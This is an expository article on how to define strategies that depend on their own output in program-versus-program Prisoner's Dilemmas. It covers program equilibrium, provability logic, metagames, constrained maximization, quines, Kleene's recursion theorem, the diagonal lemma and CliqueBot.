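# Conditional cooperation and self-reference: how to define a strategy that depends on its own output

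## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

In conditional cooperation, a player cooperates only if the other player meets some condition, usually that the other cooperates too. When both players adopt this rule and must choose at the same time, each choice depends on the other, so an exact statement of the rule refers to its own result. Since the 1980s, economists, logicians and computer scientists have studied this problem by replacing the players with computer programs, because a program that receives the other program's text can base its choice on what the other program will do. They usually use the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

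### The game and its payoffs

RAND Corporation researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker then supplied the story that made it famous. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same bargain. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent means cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing means defecting.

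The table uses numbers in place of the sentences. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row, and the second goes to the player who picks the column.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the standard payoffs. Any other numbers would create the same dilemma as long as defecting alone is best, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone.

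If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns one unit more either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and Row can see this without knowing anything about Column. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that defection has the better worst case, which is 0 rather than −1 with the standard payoffs.

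The dominance argument compares Row's two options while holding Column's choice fixed. That is the right comparison when the players are opaque to each other, as *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) puts it, because Column can see nothing about how Row decides and so cannot respond to it.

### Why anyone would want a conditional rule

Some theorists have nonetheless defended cooperation in a single play. Anatol Rapoport put forward the main argument in 1966, and Howard restates it. If two fully rational players know everything about the situation, including each other's rationality, they must reach the same answer, like two competent pupils working on the same sum. They will therefore either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 0 each, so they should cooperate.

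Douglas Hofstadter took up the idea in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He called reasoners "superrational" if each relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on this too, and so on. When he put a one-shot dilemma to twenty friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated, so under his payoffs each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Superrational reasoning benefits players only if they all accept it, and a player who cannot see the others cannot tell whether they do.

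Ken Binmore raised the opposite worry in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), in a passage quoted in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014). He required that a rational player cope with opponents who reason differently and be able to exploit their bad play. Otherwise, the theorist is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that he played correctly. Under Binmore's requirement, a rational player defects against an opponent who always cooperates and gets the payoff of 3.

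Rapoport and Hofstadter give players a reason to cooperate with an opponent who decides the same way they do, and Binmore gives a reason not to cooperate with everybody. A player who accepts both reasons wants a rule that makes cooperation depend on the opponent. Similarly, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) write in *Program equilibrium* that each prisoner would like to make a commitment contingent on the other's commitment, and that the hard part is to say precisely what that means.

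### The program game

Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, but he also suggested the setting in which later writers achieved it. If machines play the game, they can exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they move. Howard built on this by assuming that the players know each other's algorithms, instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational, which is vague until someone defines "rational".

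In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the other program's text as input and returns "cooperate" (C) or "defect" (D), and the table above gives the payoffs. X(Y) = C means that program X cooperates when it plays against program Y. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz traces the possibility back to John von Neumann's observation that a machine can both execute a program as a list of instructions and read it as a file. He requires every program to reach an action whatever the other programs are, and he ensures this by using a programming language without loops, so that every run ends. The set-up also assumes that each program receives the true text of the other. Barasz and colleagues concede that such perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

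The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. They correspond to the two choices in the ordinary game and are useful test opponents because their moves are known in advance.

Dominance no longer settles the matter once programs can read each other. A player who switches to a different program also changes the input that the opponent's program receives, and so may change the opponent's action. Suppose that the opponent submits a program that defects if the text in front of it is DefectBot's and cooperates otherwise. Against this opponent DefectBot earns 0 and CooperateBot earns 2, so DefectBot does not dominate. (The opponent in this example is hardly prudent: a copy of DefectBot with one extra blank space in its text would earn 3.)

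Tennenholtz's solution concept for such games is the program equilibrium: a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Write u₁(p, q) and u₂(p, q) for the two players' payoffs when the first submits p and the second submits q. Then (p, q) is a program equilibrium if

u₁(p′, q) ≤ u₁(p, q) for every program p′, and u₂(p, q′) ≤ u₂(p, q) for every program q′.

This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Two DefectBots form one, since no program can score more than 0 against DefectBot. Two CooperateBots do not, since either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to DefectBot. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's source code, but mutual cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium too. In Tennenholtz's example, both programs cooperate only with exact copies of their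 own text.

Program equilibrium is a property of a pair of programs, but Barasz and colleagues also define a useful property of a single program that holds against every opponent. A program X is unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, express the same property in terms of outcomes. An unexploitable program may end up in mutual cooperation, in mutual defection or as the lone defector, but never as the lone cooperator. With the standard payoffs, it never receives −1. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. CooperateBot is exploitable because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

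### Proofs about programs

A program designed to cooperate only with cooperators has to establish what its opponent will do, and the best-studied method is to search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking one takes no insight, and a machine can do it. The axioms in most of this work are those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has a symbol S for "the next number after", so that S(0) is 1 and S(S(0)) is 2, and two of its axioms describe addition:

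x + 0 = x
x + S(y) = S(x + y)

A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes a few lines. The second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). The first gives S(0) + 0 = S(0). Substituting this gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), which is 1 + 1 = 2. PA also has the principle of induction, by which a statement holds for all numbers if it holds for 0 and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next.

PA's statements are only about numbers, but a text can be encoded as a number, which is how computers already store it. In the common ASCII code, the letter C is 67 and D is 68, so the text "CD" can be the number 67 × 256 + 68 = 17,220. Longer texts become larger numbers in the same way. The logician Kurt Gödel introduced codings of this kind in 1931, and the number that stands for a text is called its Gödel number. Every program's source code, every sentence and every proof has one. Since a computer's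 steps are simple operations on such numbers, "program X cooperates with program Y" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, which PA may be able to prove.

"There is a proof of this sentence" is also a statement of arithmetic, because it means that some number encodes a correct proof ending in that sentence. For a sentence φ, logicians write this statement as □φ and read it "it is provable in PA that φ". Levine distinguishes it from the similar-looking PA ⊢ φ, which mathematicians use to state, from outside the theory, that a PA proof of φ exists. The sentence □φ belongs to the language of PA itself, so it can be a line in a proof, and a program can search for proofs about what other programs can prove.

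Truth, provability and provable provability are easy to confuse, and most mistakes in this area come from confusing them. We can distinguish them using only DefectBot, by comparing what it takes to refute φ, □φ and □□φ, where φ is the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates with CooperateBot".

PA refutes φ with ease, since DefectBot's text contains a single instruction and that instruction is to defect.

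The sentence □φ is also false if PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that it cooperates would be a contradiction. But this argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. "There is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates" is therefore true, but PA cannot prove it. Barasz and colleagues point out that PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, can prove it.

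The sentence □□φ means that PA proves that PA proves φ. It is also false, but refuting it amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 cannot prove this, for the same reason that PA could not prove its own consistency. The refutation needs PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1 as a further axiom.

If PA proves a sentence, then PA can also prove that it does so, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. PA cannot in general go the other way, from □φ to φ. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that □φ implies φ only when it can prove φ itself. This limit affects how programs behave. A program that cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates will defect against DefectBot, because no such proof exists. A human reader can see that the program defects, but PA cannot prove it, so a third program that waits for a PA proof of this will wait forever.

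### The nested rule and three tests for it

The nested rule combines these pieces: cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates if and only if I cooperate. The first "if and only if" determines what the player does, and the second describes the kind of opponent it cooperates with, one that cooperates exactly when the player does. The rule is meant to exclude both DefectBot, which never cooperates, and CooperateBot, which would cooperate anyway and so gives the player no reason to repay it. An opponent that follows the same rule should qualify.

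The rule is so far only an English sentence. A formal version must return an action against every opponent, be unexploitable, and cooperate with others like itself, preferably including programs that implement the same policy with different code. DefectBot meets the first two requirements but never cooperates, while CooperateBot cooperates with its own kind but can be exploited.

If a program X passes all three, then two copies of X form a program equilibrium. The two copies earn 2 each. Suppose one player submits a different program Y instead. If X cooperates with Y, then Y must be cooperating with X, since X is unexploitable, and Y earns 2. If X defects, Y earns 0 or −1. The player therefore gains nothing by switching.

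Binmore's requirement is stricter than the three tests. A program can pass all three and still cooperate with CooperateBot, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting.

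## Why the rule is circular when stated plainly

The nested rule doesn't specify what "cooperates" means. It may mean the action the opponent ends up taking, the result of running the opponent's program, or the way the opponent's action depends on the player's. The rule fails against some opponents under the first two readings. The third gives a usable strategy, but only to one of the two players.

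### The rule as a statement about outputs

Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second program cooperates with the first". P ↔ Q means "P if and only if Q", which is true when P and Q are both true or both false. If the first program follows the nested rule, the two actions must make A ↔ (B ↔ A) true. There are four combinations of actions to check.

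| First program | Second program | B ↔ A | A ↔ (B ↔ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | true | true |
| Cooperates | Defects | false | false |
| Defects | Cooperates | false | true |
| Defects | Defects | true | false |

The last column is true in the two rows where the second program cooperates and false in the other two, so the formula is equivalent to B. Regrouping gives the same result, because the order and grouping of terms in a chain of ↔ signs don't affect its truth value. A ↔ (B ↔ A) is equivalent to (A ↔ A) ↔ B, and since A ↔ A is always true, this reduces to B. The rule was supposed to determine what the first program does, but it is equivalent to the statement that the second program cooperates.

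Against DefectBot, B is false. "B ↔ A" is then equivalent to ¬A ("A is false"), so the rule becomes A ↔ ¬A, meaning the player cooperates if and only if it defects. If the player cooperates, the two actions differ, so the rule requires it to defect. If it defects, the two actions match, so the rule requires it to cooperate. No action satisfies the formula, which has the same form as the liar paradox, "this sentence is false".

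CooperateBot always cooperates, so B is true and "B ↔ A" is equivalent to A. The rule then becomes A ↔ A. Cooperating and defecting both satisfy this, so the rule doesn't exclude CooperateBot, although it was meant to.

Two players do better when both follow the rule. The first player's rule is then equivalent to B, the claim that the second player cooperates, and the second player's rule is equivalent to A, the claim that the first player cooperates. Both claims hold only if both players cooperate, so mutual cooperation is the only solution. But an outside observer finds this solution by combining the two claims. The first player's own rule gives the first player no instruction, because it is equivalent only to a claim about the second player.

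The simpler matching rule, "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates", is A ↔ B. It gives the right answer against both of the simple test opponents but fails against some others. When two players follow it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. When the opponent does the opposite of what the player does, B is equivalent to ¬A, so the rule again becomes A ↔ ¬A.

| Opponent | Solutions under the matching rule | Solutions under the nested rule |
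|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | One: both cooperate | Two: the player may do either |
| DefectBot | One: both defect | None |
| Does the same as the player | Two: both cooperate or both defect | One: both cooperate |
| Does the opposite of the player | None | One: the player defects, the opponent cooperates |

The two rules fail against complementary halves of this list. To see why, let f(a) be the opponent's action when the player takes action a. The matching rule requires a = f(a), which means that a is a fixed point of f. A constant f has one fixed point, an f that returns its input has two, and an f that swaps the two actions has none. The nested rule requires f(a) = C. If f is constant, either both actions meet this condition or neither does. If f depends on the player's action, exactly one does.

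Both rules are safe wherever they have a solution, in the sense that the player never cooperates alone, because the "cooperates, defects" row makes both formulas false. But neither rule is guaranteed to have exactly one solution.

### Searching for outcomes that fit together

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge built a framework in which players can state such rules directly. They wanted to keep the idea of "I'll cooperate if he will" without Tennenholtz's requirement that the two programs have identical texts. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically on every input, so the framework could not use that test instead. They therefore borrowed from model checking, a family of methods for automatically checking whether a system with finitely many states has a given property.

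In this framework, a strategy is a decision tree, and each branch has a guard, a condition that must be true if the player takes that branch. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma the tree has one fork, where the player cooperates if the guard is true and defects otherwise. The guard may refer to any player's action, including that of the player using the strategy. An outcome is coherent if the guards justify every action in it, regardless of the payoffs. To test an outcome, one assumes that it has happened, evaluates all the guards, and checks that they lead back to the same actions.

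The Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, and van der Hoek and colleagues give examples in which none, one, two, three or all four are coherent. No outcome is coherent when the first player cooperates if and only if it defects, whatever the second player does. Any pairing of CooperateBots and DefectBots has one coherent outcome. There are two when each player cooperates if and only if the other does. Three are coherent when the first player cooperates if and only if both cooperate and the second defects if and only if both defect, because these rules exclude only the outcome in which the first player cooperates alone. All four are coherent when each player cooperates if and only if it cooperates.

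They also try a rule close to the nested one, which is to cooperate if and only if, given that I cooperate, the opponent cooperates too. This is A ↔ (A → B), where P → Q ("if P, then Q") is false only when P is true and Q is false. By their own definition, mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome between two players with this rule, although they state that mutual defection is coherent too. If both players defect, A is false, which makes A → B true, so the rule requires cooperation. Weakening the inner "if and only if" to "if" therefore removes the extra solution between two followers. It also settles the case of CooperateBot, where the player must cooperate. It does not help against DefectBot, where A → B amounts to ¬A and the contradiction returns. This is Curry's paradox, in which a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then B" implies B, even when B is the false claim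 that DefectBot cooperates.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome is coherent if a graph of which decisions depend on which others contains no circle. One can find that outcome by first evaluating the decisions that depend on nothing, then those that depend only on decisions already settled, and so on. Conditional cooperation therefore causes no logical difficulty when players meet repeatedly and each decision depends only on earlier ones. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so two tit-for-tat players have one coherent outcome, in which they always cooperate. If they instead copy each other's move in the current round, every round separately allows mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so ten rounds have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, coherent outcomes.

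Circular rules can still have a single solution, as they do when two followers of the nested rule depend on each other. A computer can quickly check whether a given outcome is coherent, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses the liar-like rules to turn a logical formula into a game. Each variable has a player who is free to choose "true" or "false", and one additional player stays idle if and only if the formula is false and that player acts. This player cannot stay idle, because the rule allows that only if the player also acts. Acting is consistent with the rule only if the formula is true, so a coherent outcome exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

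Barasz and colleagues object that in many interesting cases there are several fixed points or none, so the approach does not yield an algorithm. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter account of their work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, repeats the objection. Van der Hoek and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection and answered that a game may also have no Nash equilibrium, one or several, and that this does not make Nash equilibrium an inappropriate concept.

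The answer is fair when coherence is used to describe what a pair of strategies permits, but it does not help someone who has to submit a program, because a program must return one action. Suppose two matching players each compute the coherent outcomes, find mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and have to pick one. If the first picks mutual cooperation and the second picks mutual defection, the first cooperates alone and receives −1, and this outcome is not coherent. A shared convention for choosing among outcomes would prevent this, but only between programs whose programmers had agreed on it beforehand. If no outcome is coherent, the program has nothing to choose from and needs a separate instruction.

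Another result from van der Hoek and colleagues supports the objection. They translate the guards into a logic program, a set of "if this, then that" statements, and compare coherence with a stricter standard from logic programming, which counts a statement as true or false only if the program forces that conclusion. For two matching players, this standard leaves both actions undefined, because the matching rule itself gives no reason for either action. To recover mutual cooperation and mutual defection, van der Hoek and colleagues have to add a statement that each player takes exactly one action at a time.

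### The rule as a procedure

A programmer might try to avoid solving equations by having the program find out what the opponent does. J. V. Howard describes the obvious method: read the opponent's program, simulate what it will do when it receives one's own program as input, and then decide. Let M be a program that follows the matching rule in this way. Against an opponent Y, it runs Y with M's text as input and returns whatever Y returns. (M must hand over its own text to do this, and how a program gets hold of its own text is a separate problem.)

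M handles the simple opponents without difficulty. M(CooperateBot) runs CooperateBot, which returns C, so M returns C. M(DefectBot) likewise returns D. When M meets a second copy of the same program, here labelled M′ to keep the two apart, the calls run as follows:

1. M(M′) starts. It needs the result of M′(M), so it runs M′(M).
2. M′(M) starts. It needs the result of M(M′), so it runs M(M′).
3. M(M′) starts. It needs the result of M′(M), so it runs M′(M).

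The call in line 3 is the same as the call in line 1, so the same steps repeat. Every call needs the result of a later one, and none returns an action. On a real computer, the program would stop only when it ran out of memory.

The equation for this pair has two solutions, but the computation runs forever and finds neither. It also runs forever if M meets a program that simulates its opponent and then does the opposite, although that equation has no solution. We therefore can't tell from an endless run whether the rule allows more than one outcome or none.

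The nested rule is worse as a procedure. A program N that followed it literally would run the opponent to get the opponent's action, run itself to get its own action, and cooperate if the two actions were the same. Against DefectBot, the first step quickly returns D. The second step requires N to compute N(DefectBot), which is the computation it is already running. N therefore never returns an answer against any opponent, whereas M returns one when its opponent ignores its input.

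The obvious fix is a time limit, which Howard points out his imagined tournament needs anyway. Under a limit, a program on a fast computer may have time to work out what a program on a slow computer will do and then play the same action, a strategy Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT. Because the fast program copies it, the slow program can only choose between mutual cooperation, which earns it 2 under the standard payoffs, and mutual defection, which earns it 0. Howard likens its position to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor forecasts a person's choice and acts on the forecast before the person chooses.

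Each program can have its own limit instead of one set by the tournament. Let T(n) be the program that simulates its opponent for at most n steps, copies the opponent's action if the simulation finishes, and defects otherwise. If a program always stops, some T(n) with a large enough n can predict its moves, however complicated the program is. Howard observes that this makes a hierarchy with no program at the top.

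The hierarchy's step limits prevent endless simulation, but they do not by themselves make simulators cooperate. When T(100) plays T(10,000), it simulates its opponent for 100 steps, but the simulated opponent is simulating T(100), which is simulating the opponent, and so on. None of these nested simulations finishes within 100 steps, so T(100) reaches its limit and defects. T(10,000) also defects, either by copying T(100)'s defection if it has enough steps to simulate it, or by default if it does not. Two programs with the same limit defect against each other as well.

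In Howard's own example of cooperation across the hierarchy, the slow program compares texts instead of running a simulation. Its author knows the fast program's text and stores a copy of it in the slow program, which cooperates if its opponent's text matches that copy or its own text, and defects otherwise. In a population of one fast program and several slow ones of this kind, the fast program does best because every program cooperates with it, while slow programs of different types defect against one another. Cooperation here requires the author to know in advance which opponents to expect. Later authors stop the regress without such knowledge by having each program occasionally cooperate at random instead of simulating.

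### The rule as a policy

The inner "if and only if" can also describe how the opponent responds. A response policy specifies what a player does for each action the other player can take. There are two possible responses to each of two actions, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 policies: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player's action, and do the opposite.

This changes the meaning of "the opponent cooperates if and only if I cooperate". As a statement about outputs, it is true whenever the two actions agree, so it is true of DefectBot whenever the player defects. As a statement about policies, it is true only of the matching policy, and not of DefectBot, which would have defected even if the player had cooperated. The nested rule is now to cooperate if the opponent's policy is to match and defect if it is any of the other three. This is a policy over policies, and there are 2⁴ = 16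 such rules because each assigns one of two actions to each of four policies.

Nigel Howard (not J. V. Howard) studied games with such strategies in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) and called them metagames. According to J. V. Howard, Anatol Rapoport did not strongly press his own argument for cooperation in a single play and later supported the metagame solution instead.

Suppose Column picks one of the four response policies and Row, who can see the policy, picks one of the 16 rules. This arrangement is not circular, because Column's policy is fixed first, Row's rule then turns the policy into an action for Row, and the policy turns Row's action into an action for Column. The table shows the outcomes when Row uses the nested rule. Its last column gives what Row would have earned by taking the other action against the same policy.

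| Column's policy | Row's action | Column's action | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Row's payoff from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Match | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate | 3, −1 | −1 |

Column earns 2 by matching and at most 0 with any other policy, so Column has no reason to change. Row cannot improve either, since cooperating is the better reply to the matching policy. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the metagame, and its outcome is mutual cooperation. In fact, the table shows that the nested rule gives Row the better action against all four policies, including defection against an unconditional cooperator, as Binmore required of a rational player.

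Of the 4 × 16 = 64 possible pairs, three are equilibria. The first is the pair just described. In the second, Column matches and Row cooperates with both matchers and unconditional cooperators. In the third, both players always defect, which is an equilibrium because Column can earn no more than 0 if Row defects against every policy.

One level of conditioning would not have been enough. If Row picks a plain action while Column picks a response policy, the only equilibrium is that Row defects and Column always defects. If Column matched Row's action, Row would do better by cooperating, but once Row's cooperation is fixed, Column earns 3 by switching to always defecting. A second level removes this temptation because Row's rule responds to Column's policy, so Row defects if Column switches to always defecting.

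The argument depends on Column being bound by the policy. If Column could announce the matching policy and then choose freely, Column would do better to defect after Row had cooperated, and the original dilemma would recur in the choice of whether to follow the policy. A program game avoids this problem because players cannot depart from the programs they submit.

A more serious difficulty is that the two players cannot both use the nested rule. Row's rule takes a response policy as its input, and a response policy takes an action. If both players adopt the nested rule, each rule receives a function of policies, an input to which it assigns no action. One can add a level of rules that assign an action to each of the 16 nested rules, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules. But then only the player at the new level can respond to the nested rule, and the other player must still use a rule from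 a lower level. Putting both players at the level of response policies does not help, because the equations a = f(b) and b = g(a) are circular again. They have two solutions if both policies match the other player's action, and none if one policy matches and the other does the opposite.

The ladder therefore removes the circularity by fixing in advance who responds to whom. But the nested rule is supposed to cooperate with others that follow it, and on the ladder two followers can never meet. In a later article, *Prisoner's dilemma* (1976), Nigel Howard used a more general kind of metagame to show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, and he called that solution descriptive, not normative. An observer can conclude from an equilibrium on the ladder that cooperation is stable once the players have taken their positions, but two players in the same position can't use it to decide which of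 them goes above the other.

### The constrained maximizer

The same circularity arises in moral philosophy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to accept moral constraints on pursuing one's own interest. He compared straightforward maximizers, who always take the action that benefits them most given what others do, with constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer is ready to cooperate with people who can be expected to cooperate too, even when defecting would bring more benefit, but refuses to let others take advantage. This disposition does not rely on the threat of retaliation, so two constrained maximizers would cooperate even in the last round of a repeated game.

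Gauthier's case rests on a comparison for transparent agents, whose dispositions others can see. Jordan Howard Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (online edition 2020) presents it as a competition between two arguments. Gauthier rejects the first, which favours straightforward maximization. With the standard payoffs, a straightforward maximizer earns 3 and a constrained maximizer 2 if the partner cooperates, and both earn 0 if the partner defects. This is the dominance argument applied to dispositions instead of actions, and it has the same weakness. Gauthier endorses the second argument, in which a transparent partner responds to the agent's disposition. A straightforward maximizer then meets defection from constrained maximizers and earns 0, while two constrained maximizers cooperate and earn 2 each.

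The matching rule does not guarantee that final 2. If a constrained maximizer cooperates if and only if its partner will cooperate, two of them are like two matching players, and mutual defection fits their dispositions as well as mutual cooperation does. Holly Smith raised this problem in "Deriving Morality from Rationality" (1991). Each agent has to predict the other's decision before making its own, so knowing that both are constrained maximizers does not establish that they will cooperate.

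One might instead make cooperation depend on the partner's disposition, by defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers and with nobody else. This definition contains the term it defines. Suppose that Ann and Bob deal only with each other, and that both cooperate. We can consistently classify both as constrained maximizers, since each has cooperated with one, or classify neither as one, since each has then cooperated with someone who does not qualify. If Ann cooperates and Bob defects, no classification is consistent, because Ann qualifies if and only if Bob does, while Bob qualifies if and only if Ann does not. Like the rules about actions, the definition has two solutions in one case and none in the other.

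Sobel's *Constrained Maximization* (online edition 2020) describes difficulties in interpreting even Gauthier's most detailed account of the idea, restates it, and suggests improvements. Peter Danielson took a more practical approach in *Artificial Morality* (1992), writing the agents as programs in the logic-based language Prolog and letting them play. This is a definite test of the charge of circularity, because a disposition can run and return an action only if it is coherent.

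Danielson also argued for a disposition stricter than Gauthier's. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when doing so is both necessary and sufficient for the other player's cooperation, so it defects against unconditional cooperators. This is the nested rule, read as a rule about how the opponent responds. A program that tested the condition by running its opponent would loop when it met a copy of itself, as M does. Comparing texts avoids the loop because a program can check whether two texts are identical without running either, provided it has its own text.

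## Giving a program access to its own text

A program can refer to its own text, for instance to compare it with the opponent's text or to pass it to a simulation. It can also refer to its own output, as a literal reading of the nested rule requires. Any program can have access to its own text, whatever it does with it, but the same is not guaranteed for its output, which does not exist until the calculation that refers to it has ended.

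Some versions of the program game give each program its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language includes an expression, MYPROGRAM, that stands for the text of the program containing it. But if a program receives only its opponent's text, its author has to build the self-reference from ordinary instructions.

### A program that prints its own text

A quine, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own text without reading it from anywhere. It stores a template and builds the full text from that. It cannot store a full copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on, making the program infinitely long.

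Let fill(x, y) be the text x with the symbol # replaced by the text y in quotation marks. Filling "say #" with "hello", for example, gives: say "hello". The template for the quine is

```
t = #; print fill(t, t)
```

and filling the template with itself gives the finished program:

```
t = "t = #; print fill(t, t)"; print fill(t, t)
```

When the program runs, it does the following:

1. It stores the template under the name t.
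2. It computes fill(t, t), which means that it takes the template and replaces the # with the template in quotation marks.
3. It prints the result, which is the finished program, character for character.

A working version in Python is `s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`, where %r does the job of #.

A program can use its own text without printing it. If the template contains "me = fill(t, t)" instead of the print instruction, any instructions after it can use "me" as the full text of the program they belong to. The simulating program M from the previous section can use this method to get the text that it passes to its opponent.

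### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. Write run(p, x) for the output of program p on input x, and identify each program with the number that encodes its text. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for every computable function h of two arguments there is a program e such that

run(e, x) ≃ h(e, x) for every input x.

The sign ≃ means that either both sides have the same value or neither computation ends. We can think of h(y, x) as specifying what a program should do with input x if its own text were y. The theorem guarantees that some program meets this specification when y is its actual text.

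The proof needs a counterpart of fill. Let load(p, y) be the program that stores y and, on input x, runs the two-input program p on y and x. A computer can write out this program by a simple operation on texts, so load is computable, and by definition

run(load(p, y), x) ≃ run(p, y, x).

Now consider the function h(load(y, y), x). It is computable because h and load are, so some program p computes it from y and x. Let e be load(p, p). Then

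run(e, x) ≃ run(p, p, x) ≃ h(load(p, p), x) = h(e, x).

The first step follows from the definition of load, the second from what p computes, and the third from the definition of e.

Many readers find it hard to see why this works even after checking every step. Owings (1973), in *Diagonalization and the Recursion Theorem*, complained that the popular proofs are "barbarically short" and set out to give a more intuitive one. According to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, some of Kleene's students asked him how he had found the proof, and he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just fiddled with one of the hypotheses.

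### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs. Let ψ(x) be a formula of arithmetic with one free variable, that is, with a gap x where a number can go. The lemma states that there is a sentence δ such that

PA ⊢ δ ↔ ψ(⌜δ⌝),

where ⌜δ⌝ is the Gödel number of δ. If ψ(x) means "sentence number x has no proof in PA", for instance, then δ is equivalent to the statement that δ itself has no proof. Gödel used a sentence of this kind in 1931 to prove his incompleteness theorems.

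The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the construction. Let subst(n, m) be the Gödel number of the sentence that results from putting the number m into the gap of formula number n. This is a computable operation, so PA has a formula Sub(n, m, y) that expresses "y = subst(n, m)". Define

β(x) := ∃y (ψ(y) ∧ Sub(x, x, y)).

β(x) means that putting x into the gap of formula number x gives a sentence with the property ψ. Let k be the Gödel number of β(x), and let δ be β(k). Then δ means that putting k into formula number k gives a sentence with the property ψ. Formula number k is β(x), so putting k into it gives β(k), which is δ. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves that Sub(k, k, y) holds exactly when y = ⌜δ⌝, and therefore that δ is equivalent to ψ(⌜δ⌝).

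All three constructions fill a template with the template's own code:

| | Quine | Recursion theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | fill(x, y) | load(p, y) | subst(n, m) |
| Template | The text containing # | The program p for h(load(y, y), x) | The formula β(x), with number k |
| Template filled with itself | The finished program | e = load(p, p) | δ = β(k) |
| Result | Prints its own text | run(e, x) ≃ h(e, x) | δ ↔ ψ(⌜δ⌝) |

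In *Fixed points and self-reference*, Smullyan (1984) derived Gödel's argument and a generalization of the recursion theorem from the same construction. *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* derives both in a similar way, and traces Gödel's proof back to Georg Cantor's diagonal argument in set theory to dispel the impression that it is a "magic trick".

### Why the text does not settle the output

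The recursion theorem also applies when the specification mentions the program's own output. Suppose that h(y, x) runs program y on x and returns the opposite action. Since h is computable, there is a program e for which either run(e, x) equals the opposite of run(e, x) or neither has a value. No action is its own opposite, so this program for the liar-like rule A ↔ ¬A runs forever.

If h(y, x) runs program y on x and returns y's action, every program meets the specification, including CooperateBot and DefectBot. But the program that the proof constructs runs forever, because it rebuilds its own text and runs it, which starts the same process again.

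The theorem therefore removes one of the two obstacles to running the nested rule. The literal program N can obtain its own text, but it then has to run that text to compute its own action, so it loops as before. The theorem guarantees an action only if h has a value for every y and x.

### CliqueBot

Comparing two texts always ends. Let h(y, x) be C if x = y and D otherwise. The recursion theorem then gives a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. In the notation used for the quine, its template is

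```
t = #; me = fill(t, t); if opponent = me then return C else return D
```

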